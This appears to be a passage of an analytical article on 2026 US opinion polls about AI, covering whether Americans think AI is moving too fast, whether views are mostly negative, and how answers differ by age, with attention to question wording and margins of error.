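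Pressure to use AI is another possible explanation. Between the waves, the share of pupils whose schools have rules on AI rose from 51% to 74%, and the share who can access AI tools from school computers rose from 36% to 49%. Hrynowski told Walsh that schools and workplaces were adopting AI faster than young people, who feel that they have to keep up. Julie Lee, a psychologist who studies Gen Z, told CBS that many of her young patients feel that others are pushing the technology on them with a "just deal with it" attitude.

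This idea somewhat conflicts with Hrynowski's view that guidance from teachers makes students more hopeful. Many more schools had AI rules in 2026, and most schools with rules allowed some use of AI, yet hope fell across the generation. Schools may, however, set rules without giving much guidance. The published results also can't rule out that pupils became more hopeful while older members of Gen Z lost hope faster than the average suggests.

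## Do about 70% of Americans think AI is moving too fast?

A clear majority of Americans think so, but 70% is near the top of the range. In five national polls in 2026, between about 60% and 71% of respondents said AI is moving too fast. Unlike the Gallup Gen Z survey, these polls cover adults of all ages. Their results differ partly because only some pollsters let people answer that they weren't sure.

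### The Economist/YouGov poll

From May 9 to 11, YouGov asked people online, "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" Given three choices, 71% said it was moving too fast, 27% said at the right pace and 2% said too slowly. Reports that put the figure at 70% or "over 70%" were about right.

Majorities of Democrats (77%), Independents (69%) and Republicans (68%) said AI is moving "too fast." YouGov calls Democrats "slightly more likely" to say so, which is fair because their nine-point gap with Republicans has a margin of error of about eight points, based on roughly 450 Democrats and 480 Republicans in the sample.

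YouGov began with 1,953 people. It dropped 181 who didn't finish, 22 who took less than five minutes, 5 who failed attention checks and 135 for other problems with data quality. Checks like these are useful in a paid panel, where some people may click through quickly to collect the reward. The method note says that the results rest on the remaining 1,610, but every page of the results gives 1,549, and YouGov doesn't explain the difference. The published margin of error fits the smaller number. YouGov's weights have a standard deviation of 0.989 around a mean of one, so the design effect is about 1 + 0.989², or 1.98, and the margin is

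$$\frac{98}{\sqrt{1549}} \times \sqrt{1.98} \approx 3.5$$

points. With 1,610 people it would be 3.4.

The weights match the sample to the population on gender, age, race, education, region, voter registration, party and votes in the last two presidential elections. The sample's political balance should therefore be about right.

Respondents' mood about the country may have affected their answers to the question about pace. They had just answered a long series of questions about national politics, and 67% had said near the start that things in the country were "out of control". The questions about AI's effects on jobs and the economy can't have made them more worried, because those come later in the published results.

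### The effect of a "not sure" option

YouGov's three answers add up to 100%, and the results list no "not sure" option, though other questions in the same poll had one. On the question just before, about affirmative action, 34% said they weren't sure, and 24% said the same about AI's long-term impact on society. Some respondents presumably had no opinion about AI's pace either, but they had to pick an answer.

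YouGov polled 1,604 adult citizens on the subject again between May 29 and June 1, asking, "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" In that poll, 65% said too quickly, 22% said about the right pace and 1% said too slowly. This time people could also answer "Don't know", and 12% did.

It looks as if concern fell by six points in three weeks. Chance alone would rarely produce such a fall, since the margin of error on the change is about 4.6 points. But the share who thought the pace was right also fell, from 27% to 22%, which is hard to explain if people had become more relaxed about AI. Leaving out the people who didn't know gives

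$$\frac{65}{65 + 22 + 1} \approx 74\%$$

so among people with an opinion, concern was three points higher than in May, and that difference is within the margin of error. The two polls therefore give no good evidence that opinion changed in either direction.

This calculation assumes that people who don't know would divide like everyone else if they had to choose, but they might be less worried. The June figure would have stayed at 65% if none of them had picked "too quickly", and it would have been 77% if all of them had. If half had, it would have matched the May result of 71%.

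The extra option also changed how the parties compared. Between the two polls, the "too fast" share fell by ten points among Independents, to 59%, but by only two among Republicans, to 66%. In June, according to YouGov, 19% of Independents and 28% of Republicans thought the pace was about right. Nearly all of the remaining 22% of Independents and 6% of Republicans must have answered "Don't know", because hardly anyone said "too slowly". Among people with an opinion, about 75% of Independents thought AI was advancing too quickly, compared with about 70% of Republicans, even though Independents had the lowest overall "too fast" share in June.

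Pew, which also let people say they weren't sure, had found much the same in February. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% of adults said too quickly, 19% about the right pace, 2% too slowly and 16% not sure. Excluding those who weren't sure, 75% said too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports 5,119 respondents, all from a panel of randomly selected adults. This random panel and YouGov's volunteers gave similar answers, which suggests that the high figure doesn't come from the kind of people who join opt-in panels.

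YouGov changed the question's wording as well as the answers, and calls the May version only "similar". To isolate the effect of "Don't know", it would have to offer that option to a random half of one sample. Still, the explanation fits both sets of numbers and agrees with the argument by Sturgis, Roberts and Smith that people sometimes use a middle answer to say they don't know. In May, some respondents may have used "the right pace" that way.

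Both ways of asking are legitimate. The May figure shows which way Americans lean when they have to choose, including people who have barely thought about the subject. A better estimate of the share who hold the opinion firmly enough to choose it over "not sure" is 63% to 65%.

### From January to the autumn

The lowest of the five figures comes from Fox News (2026), whose pollsters interviewed 1,005 registered voters from January 23 to 26, mostly by telephone. Six in ten said the use of AI in the United States was moving too quickly, three in ten thought the pace was right and 6% said it was too slow. The question was about AI's use rather than its development, and a voter might welcome better AI models but dislike how quickly employers and schools are adopting them. The poll also leaves out people who aren't registered to vote, who made up 26% of YouGov's sample in May.

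The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran the latest of these polls from September 24 to 28. Of the 2,140 adults they interviewed, 64% said that AI technology in the US was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

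| Poll | Fieldwork, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure | Too fast, leaving out the unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, registered voters | January 23–26 | About 60% | About 30% | 6% | Not reported | Low 60s |
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov | May 9–11 | 71% | 27% | 2% | Not offered | 71% |
| YouGov | May 29–June 1 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
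| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 64% | 27% | 8% | Apparently not offered | About 65% |

The AP-NORC answers add up to 99%, so the poll probably had no "not sure" option. That makes the 71% from May a fairer comparison than YouGov's 65% in June, which is almost the same as the AP-NORC figure. The AP-NORC figure is seven points below May's, with a margin of error of about 4.2 points. Concern about AI's pace may therefore have eased since the spring, even though leaders of AI companies had begun calling for a slowdown by the time of the AP-NORC interviews.

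The share fell from 68% in May to 54% in September among Republicans, but barely changed among Democrats, going from 77% to 76%. Some Republicans may have followed President Trump, who had opposed a slowdown because he said it would give China an advantage.

The wording could also explain the difference. AP-NORC asked about AI "in the U.S.", which may have made people think of competition with other countries, a higher priority for Republicans than for Democrats. Fox also asked about the United States, and these are the two polls in which more than 2% of people said "too slow". The two pollsters may also sort people into parties differently. A pollster would have to repeat its own question to show whether Republicans changed their minds.

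### The claim that 51% find AI faster than they expected

Some reports credit the May YouGov poll with a finding that isn't in its published results. *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly* (Çelebi, 2026), an article on the technology site Dataconomy, says the poll found that AI is evolving faster than 51% of respondents had expected.

The 51% figure comes from a Quinnipiac University poll published on March 30. Quinnipiac asked adults whether AI development was moving faster than they expected, not as fast or about as fast, and 51% said faster, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. YouGov might conceivably have asked something similar, since it left two of its May questions unpublished, but a mix-up is far more likely.

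TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* could have led to the mistake, because its opening summary puts the 71% and the 51% side by side without naming a pollster for either, and it credits Quinnipiac only further down. YouGov's May poll could also have added to the confusion, since it found that 51% were pessimistic about AI's long-term impact.

The two questions measure different things. Someone can be pleased that AI is moving faster than they expected, and someone who expected rapid progress can still think it's too fast. If both polls are about right, at least 20% of Americans think AI is moving too fast even though its speed hasn't surprised them.

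### What "too fast" means

People can like AI and still think it's moving too fast. In YouGov's June poll, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, and 65% agreed that it would open up "new ways of doing things that we cannot even imagine today". Those shares add up to 130%, so at least 30% of respondents must have said both, which is nearly half of those who thought the pace too quick. Agreeing with the statement is weak evidence of enthusiasm, since the new ways could be bad. Stronger evidence is that 37% expected AI to affect them personally for the better, slightly more than the 35% who expected the opposite.

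In the May poll, 71% thought AI was moving too fast but only 51% were pessimistic about its long-term impact, so at least 20% held the first view without the second.

Ortutay and Sanders spoke to people whose opinions were similarly mixed. A science teacher in Utah regularly uses AI to prepare assignments and tests, but she worries about its effects on children and is frustrated that the president opposes regulating it. A 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico fears that people will overuse AI and become lazy, yet she said "the speed doesn't really bother me". So people who don't answer "too fast" may still have serious worries about AI.

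None of the five polls gave respondents a standard for judging AI's pace. "Too fast" could mean too fast for lawmakers to regulate AI, for workers to retrain or for researchers to make it safe. Someone who wants all AI development to stop and someone who just wants fewer chatbots at work could choose the same answer.

The answer also names no policy. Pollsters have asked about policy separately, and majorities do want the government to do more:

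- In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% said that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate the use of AI.
- The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.
- Among registered voters, 77% told Fox that it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation, according to Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*. Most also put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation.

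Even these answers don't show support for slowing AI down, because a government could require companies to test their models or disclose how they use AI without setting a limit on the pace of development.

In the AP-NORC poll, people's views on the pace of AI poorly predicted their views on policy. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Labow reports similar shares among Democrats and Republicans, despite the 22-point gap between the parties on pace. If about 80% of Republicans held that view and only 54% thought AI was developing too quickly, at least a quarter of Republicans wanted the government to prioritise human control but did not think AI was developing too quickly. About half of all adults also gave high priority to promoting technological innovation, so at least one in seven adults wanted that and thought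 AI was developing too quickly.

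## Do most Americans hold a negative view of AI?

Most do when they have to choose between a positive and a negative view. Asked in 2026 national polls whether AI is good or bad overall, 39% to 57% of Americans answered negatively and 9% to 34% positively. The negative share passed 50% only in polls that seem to have offered no neutral answer.

### The source of "just over 50%"

Axios cited "other YouGov polling" for the three-year rise from 34% to just over 50%, but didn't name the question. YouGov often asks whether "the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society will be" very positive, somewhat positive, neither, somewhat negative or very negative. That question seems the most likely source, but no published wave of it above 50% has been found. The highest is 49%, from January 2026, in YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026).

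One YouGov result does fit. In the Economist/YouGov poll of May 9 to 11, 51% said they were pessimistic about "the long-term impact of AI on society," 25% were optimistic and 24% were not sure. But Axios had just cited this poll for its figure on pace, so "other" would be an odd way to describe it.

The 34% could have come from either of two YouGov waves. *Views on AI* (YouGov, 2023) found that in June 2023, about three years before the Axios article, 19% of Americans called AI's effects on society somewhat negative and 16% very negative. Those shares add up to 35%, but because each is rounded, the total could be 34%. In December 2024, about a year and a half before the article, YouGov (2025) found 34% on its usual question.

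If Axios combined YouGov's results from June 2023 and May 2026, it compared answers to two different questions. In 2023, YouGov asked people to describe AI's overall effects, right after asking about those of the internet and the smartphone, and 25% chose "neither positive nor negative". In May 2026, it asked about the long term and offered no neutral answer. In that case, part of the 17-point rise would come from the change of question.

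The 51% may also not be a true majority, since the margin of error of ±3.5 points means the true share could be anywhere from 47.5% to 54.5%. The order of the questions may have mattered too. In the published results, this question comes right after one about how worried people were about AI replacing jobs that their families depend on. YouGov found that 74% of the very worried were pessimistic about AI's long-term impact, compared with 35% of those who weren't worried at all. The two answers would be correlated in any order, but thinking about jobs first may have pushed some undecided people towards pessimism.

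### How much negative views rose after 2023

YouGov has repeated two of its 2023 questions in much the same form, and both show a smaller rise than Axios reported.

In a YouGov (2026) survey of more than 2,000 people between February 18 and March 1, 2026, 43% considered AI's effects on society to have been negative so far, up from 35% in June 2023. The positive share was 29% both times, so the neutral or unsure share fell by as much as the negative share rose.

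The second question is about AI's future effects, with "equally positive and negative" as the middle answer. YouGov's *AI Technologies* (2023) put the negative share at 37% and the positive share at 20% that August. In the Economist/YouGov poll of March 6 to 9, 2026, 47% expected entirely or mostly negative effects and 16% expected entirely or mostly positive ones. The ten-point rise in the negative share is about twice the margin of error for that change.

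So the share of people with negative views rose by eight to ten points. But the Bentley-Gallup survey, a yearly poll of US adults, found no net rise over the same three years. The share who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

YouGov's usual question about the future has followed a similar path, falling and then recovering.

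| Fieldwork | Negative | Positive | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 15–18, 2024 | 47% | 32% | 15 |
| March 18–21, 2024 | 44% | 29% | 15 |
| December 2024 | 34% | 35% | −1 |
| March 5–7, 2025 | 40% | 30% | 10 |
| April 23–25, 2025 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 47% | 26% | 21 |
| August 8–11, 2025 | 45% | 32% | 13 |
| January 8–10, 2026 | 49% | 26% | 23 |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 46% | 31% | 15 |

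YouGov (2025) wrote that the negative share had "steadily increased" between December 2024 and June 2025. It did rise across those four waves, but the first was the lowest point in the series. In March 2024, YouGov's *AI and Employment* (2024) and *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) had already found negative shares of 47% and 44%. Two years later, YouGov's *AI* (2026) found 46%, with the same 15-point gap between negative and positive answers.

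The dip in December 2024 is hard to explain by chance. The negative share had fallen by at least ten points, and most of these waves have about 1,100 respondents, which gives a margin of error of five or six points on a change. Any change since June 2025 is less clear. The last four waves all lie between 45% and 49%, so January's 49% may not have been a real peak.

The overall share of Americans with a negative view of AI has been stable, but its partisan makeup has changed. In the two March 2024 surveys combined, about 36% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held a negative view. By January 2026, 48% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans did. The rise of about 12 points among Democrats is well outside its margin of error of about eight points, while the nine-point fall among Republicans is roughly equal to its margin. In the May poll, 59% of Democrats were pessimistic about AI's long-term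 impact, 13 points more than among Republicans.

### How a middle option changes the result

A journalist could accurately report from one NBC News poll that either "a majority" or "less than half" of respondents were negative about AI, depending on the question format. The poll put two questions to the same 1,000 registered voters between February 27 and March 3, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that 46% had a negative view of AI and 26% had a positive one. But 57% said that AI's costs outweigh its benefits and 34% said the opposite, according to The Washington Times (2026).

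Most of the difference comes from people who didn't take a side, who made up 28% of voters on the first question and 9% on the second. Among those who did take a side, 64% were negative on the first question and 63% on the second.

Other pollsters' questions differ in the same way:

- Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI "will do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in people's day-to-day life. It listed no middle answer, as the trend tables from Quinnipiac University (2026) show.
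- Pew asked in February about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years. The results, in Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026), include "equally positive and negative" and "not sure".
- The Annenberg center asked in June and July about the next ten years, and whether "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on the U.S. will be" positive, negative or equal. The result, from Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), was close to the 42% negative that it had found in February and March.
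- Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did.

The table orders these results by how many people chose the middle answer. The last column leaves out everyone who was neutral or unsure.

| Poll, 2026 | Middle answer | Negative | Middle | Positive | Negative, among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, costs and benefits | Apparently none | 57% | – | 34% | 63% |
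| Quinnipiac, day-to-day life | None | 55% | – | 34% | 62% |
| YouGov, May 9–11 | None, but "not sure" | 51% | – | 25% | 67% |
| YouGov, March 31–April 2 | Neither | 46% | 17% | 31% | 60% |
| YouGov, March 6–9 | Equally both | 47% | 27% | 16% | 75% |
| Pew | Equally both | 40% | 31% | 16% | 71% |
| Annenberg, June–July | Equal | 39% | 35% | 18% | 68% |
| Gallup | Equal amounts | 39% | 52% | 9% | 81% |

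Negative views are a majority in the first three rows. In the next four, they are the most common answer but less than half. In Gallup's poll, negative answers lead positive ones by 30 points, but the middle answer alone outnumbers both. The polls also differ in wording and time frame, so the middle option isn't the only reason their results vary.

A simple calculation shows how close the lower figures are to a majority. If *N* is the negative percentage and *P* the positive one, the share of the remaining people who would have to lean negative to bring the total to half is

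$$\frac{50 - N}{100 - N - P}$$

This is 21% (11/52) for Gallup, 23% for Pew, 26% for Annenberg and 17% for YouGov's survey of March 31 to April 2. In the NBC poll, the share of voters who were neutral or unsure was 19 points lower on the second question than on the first. Negative answers gained 11 of those 19 points, well over half. If neutral people in the other polls leaned negative at anything like that rate, a forced choice would produce a negative majority in all of them.

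As with the question about pace, though, a forced choice only shows which way people lean. "Most Americans view AI negatively" overstates how many would choose a negative answer if they also had a neutral option.

The wording of the middle answer matters too. Two YouGov surveys taken three weeks apart in the spring found about the same negative share, 47% and 46%. But the positive share was 16% when the middle answer was "equally positive and negative" and 31% when it was "neither positive nor negative". People who expect AI to do a lot of good and a lot of harm may feel that "neither" doesn't describe their view, and 61% of respondents in the second survey thought AI would affect society a lot. Some of them may choose "somewhat positive" instead. The other answers also differed, and "somewhat positive" is easier to agree with than "mostly positive", so the middle answer may not explain the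 whole difference.

"Don't know" answers can have a similar effect. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found 45% negative and 32% positive in the survey of August 8 to 11. Three days later YouGov began another survey, also published as *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that asked people to weigh AI's benefits for society against its drawbacks. Only 36% said the drawbacks were greater, while 25% said the benefits were, 20% called them about equal, and 19% didn't know.

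### Negative answers outnumber positive ones

In every 2026 poll above, negative answers about AI's overall effects outnumber positive ones. The lead ranges from 14 points, on YouGov's question about effects so far, to 31 points, in the Economist/YouGov poll of March 6 to 9. A lead has a wider margin of error than a single percentage because a person who switches sides lowers one percentage and raises the other. The margin for YouGov's 15-point lead in the spring is about seven points, so chance can't explain even one of the smallest leads. Negative answers lead among both randomly recruited respondents and paid volunteers.

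The lead of negative over positive views is much smaller, or disappears, when people consider their own lives. In YouGov's survey of March 31 to April 2, 28% expected AI to affect their own life negatively and 31% positively. Pew Research Center found 31% negative and 23% positive, a lead of eight points compared with 24 for society. YouGov (2026) notes that Americans are also more positive about themselves than about the country on many other topics.

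Quinnipiac's result for day-to-day life doesn't fit this pattern, and the missing middle option can't fully explain why. Even among people who took a side, 62% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good, while about 47% gave YouGov a negative answer about their own life. People may understand "harm" differently from "negative effects". Quinnipiac also interviews by telephone, while YouGov surveys online volunteers, who may be more comfortable with technology.

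Opinion also depends on what AI is used for. Quinnipiac University found that 64% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in education and 27% expected the reverse, a wider gap than for daily life. It described Americans as divided on AI in health care.

Regular AI users, who make up 22% of Americans, are the clearest exception. In March, 39% of them told YouGov that AI's effects on society would be mostly or entirely positive, and 26% expected the opposite. Among people who had neither used AI nor seen anyone else use it, 60% expected negative effects and 2% positive ones.

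## Are young Americans more pessimistic about AI than older ones?

Surveys of randomly recruited people find that young adults are more likely than older adults to expect AI to do harm, and young adults' views have worsened faster since 2023. But in the poll behind the 70% figure, adults under 30 were less likely than people aged 65 and over to say AI is moving too fast, and they were the most optimistic age group about its long-term impact. Coverage of the booing did not mention these findings.

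### The Economist/YouGov poll by age

YouGov found that 64% of adults under 30 thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 79% of those aged 65 and over. A third of the under-30s said the pace was about right, a larger share than in any other age group. Among all adults, 71% said "too fast", and that share would have been about 73% without the under-30s.

The 15-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups in the Economist poll is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap has a margin of error of about ten points if each group made up about a fifth of the weighted sample, as in CBS News/YouGov (2026), a poll from the same week.

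Under-30s were more optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society (33%) than people aged 45 to 64 (19%), the least optimistic group. Among under-30s, 45% also thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would create economic gains that benefit everyone, compared with less than a third of people aged 45 and over. But younger adults worried more than older ones about losing the jobs their families depend on.

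Pessimists clearly outnumbered optimists at every age, even among under-30s, the most optimistic group. Most under-30s thought it unlikely that everyone would gain.

### Age and pace in other polls

YouGov found a similar pattern three weeks later. In its May 29 to June 1 poll, 28% of adults under 45 thought AI was advancing at about the right pace, compared with 18% of those 45 and older. But majorities of all age groups said it was advancing too quickly.

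The oldest Americans had also been the most cautious a year earlier. In May 2025, the Axios Harris Poll asked 2,123 adults whether companies should "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports that 91% of baby boomers wanted this, as did 77% of Generation X, 63% of millennials and 74% of Gen Z. Gen Z was thus already more cautious than millennials, the generation just above it. The high figures aren't surprising, since few people would object to getting something right the first time.

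In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, the Pew Research Center found almost no age difference in views on whether AI was advancing too quickly. In each age group, between 61% and 65% said it was (Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson, 2026, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*).

Pew and YouGov may disagree less than it seems, because only Pew offered a "not sure" answer, and older people use that answer more. When Pew asked about AI's impact on society, 21% of those aged 65 and over weren't sure, compared with 8% of under-30s. Suppose the same shares were unsure about pace, and that 63% of both groups said "too quickly". Leaving out the unsure would give

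$$\frac{63}{100-21} \approx 80\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{63}{100-8} \approx 68\%$$

for the oldest and youngest groups, which is close to YouGov's 79% and 64%. Much of the age gap in the May poll could therefore come from older people who had no firm opinion and picked "too fast" when they had to choose.

By the autumn, under-30s were more concerned about AI's speed than people aged 60 or older, according to the AP-NORC poll of September 24 to 28. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), a version of the AP story by Ortutay and Sanders, reports this result. Labow gives a margin of error of ±2.9 points for the full sample of 2,140. The gap between these two age groups would have to be more than about eight points to exceed its own margin of error.

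The poll apparently had no "not sure" option, so by the reasoning above, older people should have been more likely to say "too fast". Party could explain a little of the reversal, because Republicans were 14 points less likely to say "too fast" than in YouGov's May poll, and older people are more likely to be Republicans. But if Republicans were 20 points more common among the over-60s than the under-30s, that would change the age gap by only about three points. Young people may have grown more worried over the summer, or AP-NORC may have reached different kinds of young people from those on YouGov's panel.

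### Who expects AI to do harm?

In polls that use random panels, young adults are more pessimistic than older adults about how AI will affect the country or them personally. The table combines Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* (2026), which draws on the February survey, with results from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July.

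| Share expecting a negative impact | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, on society | 48% | 39% | 38% | 35% |
| Pew Research Center, on them personally | 37% | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| Annenberg, on the US, February–March | 53% | 47% | 36% | 32% |
| Annenberg, on the US, June–July | 47% | 42% | 40% | 30% |

Annenberg's samples included only 222 and 213 people under 30, so the gaps of 21 and 17 points between its youngest and oldest groups have margins of error of about 11 points. The fall from 53% to 47% among under-30s is well within its margin of error and doesn't show that young people became less worried by the summer.

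The age gap in Pew's results is partly due to more older people being unsure what to expect. Among respondents who weren't unsure, 52% of under-30s and 44% of people aged 65 and over expected AI to have a negative impact on society, which narrows the gap from 13 points to eight. The gap on people's own lives narrows from nine points to about three. The same adjustment hardly changes Annenberg's gaps, because fewer of its older respondents were unsure.

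Annenberg's older respondents were also more likely to expect AI's impact on the US to be positive. In both waves, 21% of people aged 65 and over expected this, compared with 9% of under-30s in the spring and 11% in the summer. In the Economist/YouGov poll, by contrast, under-30s were the most optimistic.

Annenberg also asked about AI's likely impact in 13 areas, some in each wave, and under-30s were more negative than people aged 65 and over in all of them. The gap was widest on the environment, where 67% of under-30s and 35% of the older group expected a negative impact. The figures were 53% and 25% for household utility costs, and 53% and 32% for the creative arts. Majorities of both groups expected a negative impact on privacy (72% and 64%). Under-30s were more positive than negative about medical research (43% to 25%), but the older group was far more so (63% to 9%).

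These results might seem odd, because young people use AI more and frequent users tend to like it better. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In Annenberg's summer wave, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the US, compared with 40% of light users and 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Among under-30s, 37% were heavy users, 48% light users and 15% non-users. If people at each level of use had the same views whatever their age, the negative share among under-30s would have been

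$$0.37 \times 29\% + 0.48 \times 40\% + 0.15 \times 54\% \approx 38\%$$

and the same sum for people aged 65 and over gives about 42%. Use alone should therefore have made the youngest adults slightly less negative than the oldest. They were 17 points more negative, so something other than how often they use AI must account for the gap.

### Young adults' views have worsened fastest

Young adults in the Bentley-Gallup survey used to be less negative about AI than older people, but they are now more negative. Gallup reports that 47% of adults aged 18 to 29 said in 2026 that AI does more harm than good. The share was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024 and 36% in 2025, and the 11-point rise since 2025 was the largest of any age group.

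The all-adult results make it possible to estimate the figures for people aged 30 and over. If under-30s are a fifth of adults, the negative share among everyone else in 2026 was

$$\frac{39 - 0.2 \times 47}{0.8} = 37\%$$

and the same calculation gives about 43% for 2023 and 30% for 2025. In 2023, then, young adults were some 13 points less likely than their elders to say that AI does more harm than good. Two years later they were about six points more likely to say so, and in 2026 about ten.

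Older people contributed more to this reversal than the young. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of older people with negative views fell by around 13 points, while the share among young adults rose by six. Both groups became more negative at the same time only in the last year.

The 20-point rise among people under 30 between 2024 and 2026 is unlikely to be due to chance. With weighting like that in the Gallup Gen Z survey, it would be outside its margin of error even if each year's sample had only 100 people in that age group. For the one-year rise to be outside its margin of error, each year's sample would need about 300.

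The share of 18-to-29-year-olds who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly also fell, from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Among people aged 30 and over, the share with at least some trust, calculated the same way, fell only from about 31% to 29%.

Pew has asked since 2021 whether people are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. McClain and Park report the results by age, most recently for 3,488 adults surveyed June 22 to 28, 2026.

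| More concerned than excited | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

The 55% in 2026 is the first majority among under-30s and is 24 points higher than in 2021. In the other age groups, most of the rise had happened by 2023. Since then, concern has risen by 13 points among under-30s, stayed about the same among those 65 and over, and fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64.

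Under-30s are still slightly less likely than the oldest group to be mainly concerned about AI, but the gap shrank from 20 points in 2024 to four in 2026, and McClain and Park now describe the two groups as on a par. Eleven percent of under-30s are mainly excited, down from a quarter in 2021, compared with 4% of the oldest group.

The under-30 group gains and loses members every year, so the trend doesn't track the same people. Nearly all adults under 30 in 2026 belonged to Gen Z, but the 2021 group included some of the youngest millennials. About seven of the twelve birth years were the same in both surveys. If the share of people born in those years who were mainly concerned had stayed at 31%, about 89% of the newcomers would have had to be mainly concerned for the whole group to reach 55%. That isn't plausible, so many people who were already adults in 2021 must have become more worried.

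### Hope and excitement across age groups

The Gallup Gen Z survey can't show whether young people are less hopeful than older ones, because it included no one over 29. The nearest substitute is YouGov (2026), which asked 1,099 adult citizens between March 31 and April 2 how they felt "about advances in artificial intelligence (AI)". They could choose any number of ten listed feelings, eight of which are shown in the table.

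| Feeling | All adults | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 54% | 45% | 50% | 58% | 63% |
| Concerned | 47% | 39% | 45% | 50% | 53% |
| Skeptical | 38% | 40% | 37% | 36% | 38% |
| Curious | 31% | 30% | 34% | 36% | 21% |
| Hopeful | 23% | 26% | 28% | 23% | 17% |
| Scared | 23% | 20% | 23% | 24% | 24% |
| Impressed | 21% | 30% | 26% | 17% | 11% |
| Excited | 16% | 22% | 25% | 13% | 5% |

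Adults under 45 were the most hopeful and excited, and people aged 65 and over were the least. The sample had 283 people under 30 and 209 aged 65 and over, so the 17-point gap in excitement between those two groups is well outside its margin of error of about seven points. The nine-point gap in hope is roughly equal to its margin of error. The under-30s were also less cautious than the oldest group, by 18 points, and less concerned, by 14. They chose about 2.8 feelings each on average, compared with about 2.6 for the oldest group, so their lower caution and concern aren't explained by choosing fewer answers overall.

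In YouGov's poll, 26% of under-30s selected "hopeful", slightly more than the 23% of all adults who did. Gallup's figure for Gen Z was 18%, but the two pollsters' questions are too different to conclude from this that Gen Z is less hopeful than the average adult.

Gallup asked about each emotion separately, while YouGov had people choose from a list. On a list, people may tick only the two or three feelings that stand out and skip others they would have agreed with if asked, which should make Gallup's figures higher. But someone who is only faintly hopeful can choose "neither agree nor disagree" on Gallup's scale, while YouGov's list has no middle answer and ticking a box takes little effort, which should make YouGov's figures higher. The wording could also matter, because YouGov's phrase "advances in artificial intelligence" may bring progress to mind more readily than Gallup's "Artificial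 intelligence makes me hopeful".

These effects don't cancel out neatly in the results for young people. Gallup found 49% of Gen Z curious, compared with 30% of YouGov's under-30s, but only 18% hopeful, compared with 26%. Both found 22% excited. No simple correction could make the two sets of results match, particularly because Gallup's sample also included teenagers under 18.

### Why do the polls disagree?

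Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because several reports in 2026 described how young adults' views had changed rather than how they ranked against other age groups. In Pew's polling, concern rose very quickly among adults under 30, but they were still not the most concerned group. A headline about young adults' growing worry can be correct even when older people worry just as much.

Question wording explains more of the conflict. People aged 65 and over were the least likely to tell Pew in February that AI would harm society, at 35%, but the most likely to be mainly concerned about it in June, at 59%. A likely reason is that older people are more often unsure what AI will do, and people who are unsure can still be concerned. Both surveys used the same panel, and concern among the oldest group had not jumped, since it was already 56% the year before.

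YouGov's April survey shows the same effect of wording. Under-30s and people aged 65 and over were equally likely to expect negative effects on society, at 44% each, but the older group was 14 points more likely to choose "concerned". In both pollsters' results, asking about concern rather than harm shifts the age comparison by about 15 points towards older people being more worried.

Question wording doesn't explain why Pew and Annenberg found an age gap on harm but YouGov didn't. The next table shows the share of negative answers, excluding people who were neutral or unsure.

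| Survey | Panel | Under 30 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, February–March | Probability | 85% | 60% |
| Annenberg, June–July | Probability | 81% | 59% |
| Pew Research Center, February | Probability | 77% | 70% |
| YouGov, March 31–April 2 | Opt-in | 59% | 59% |

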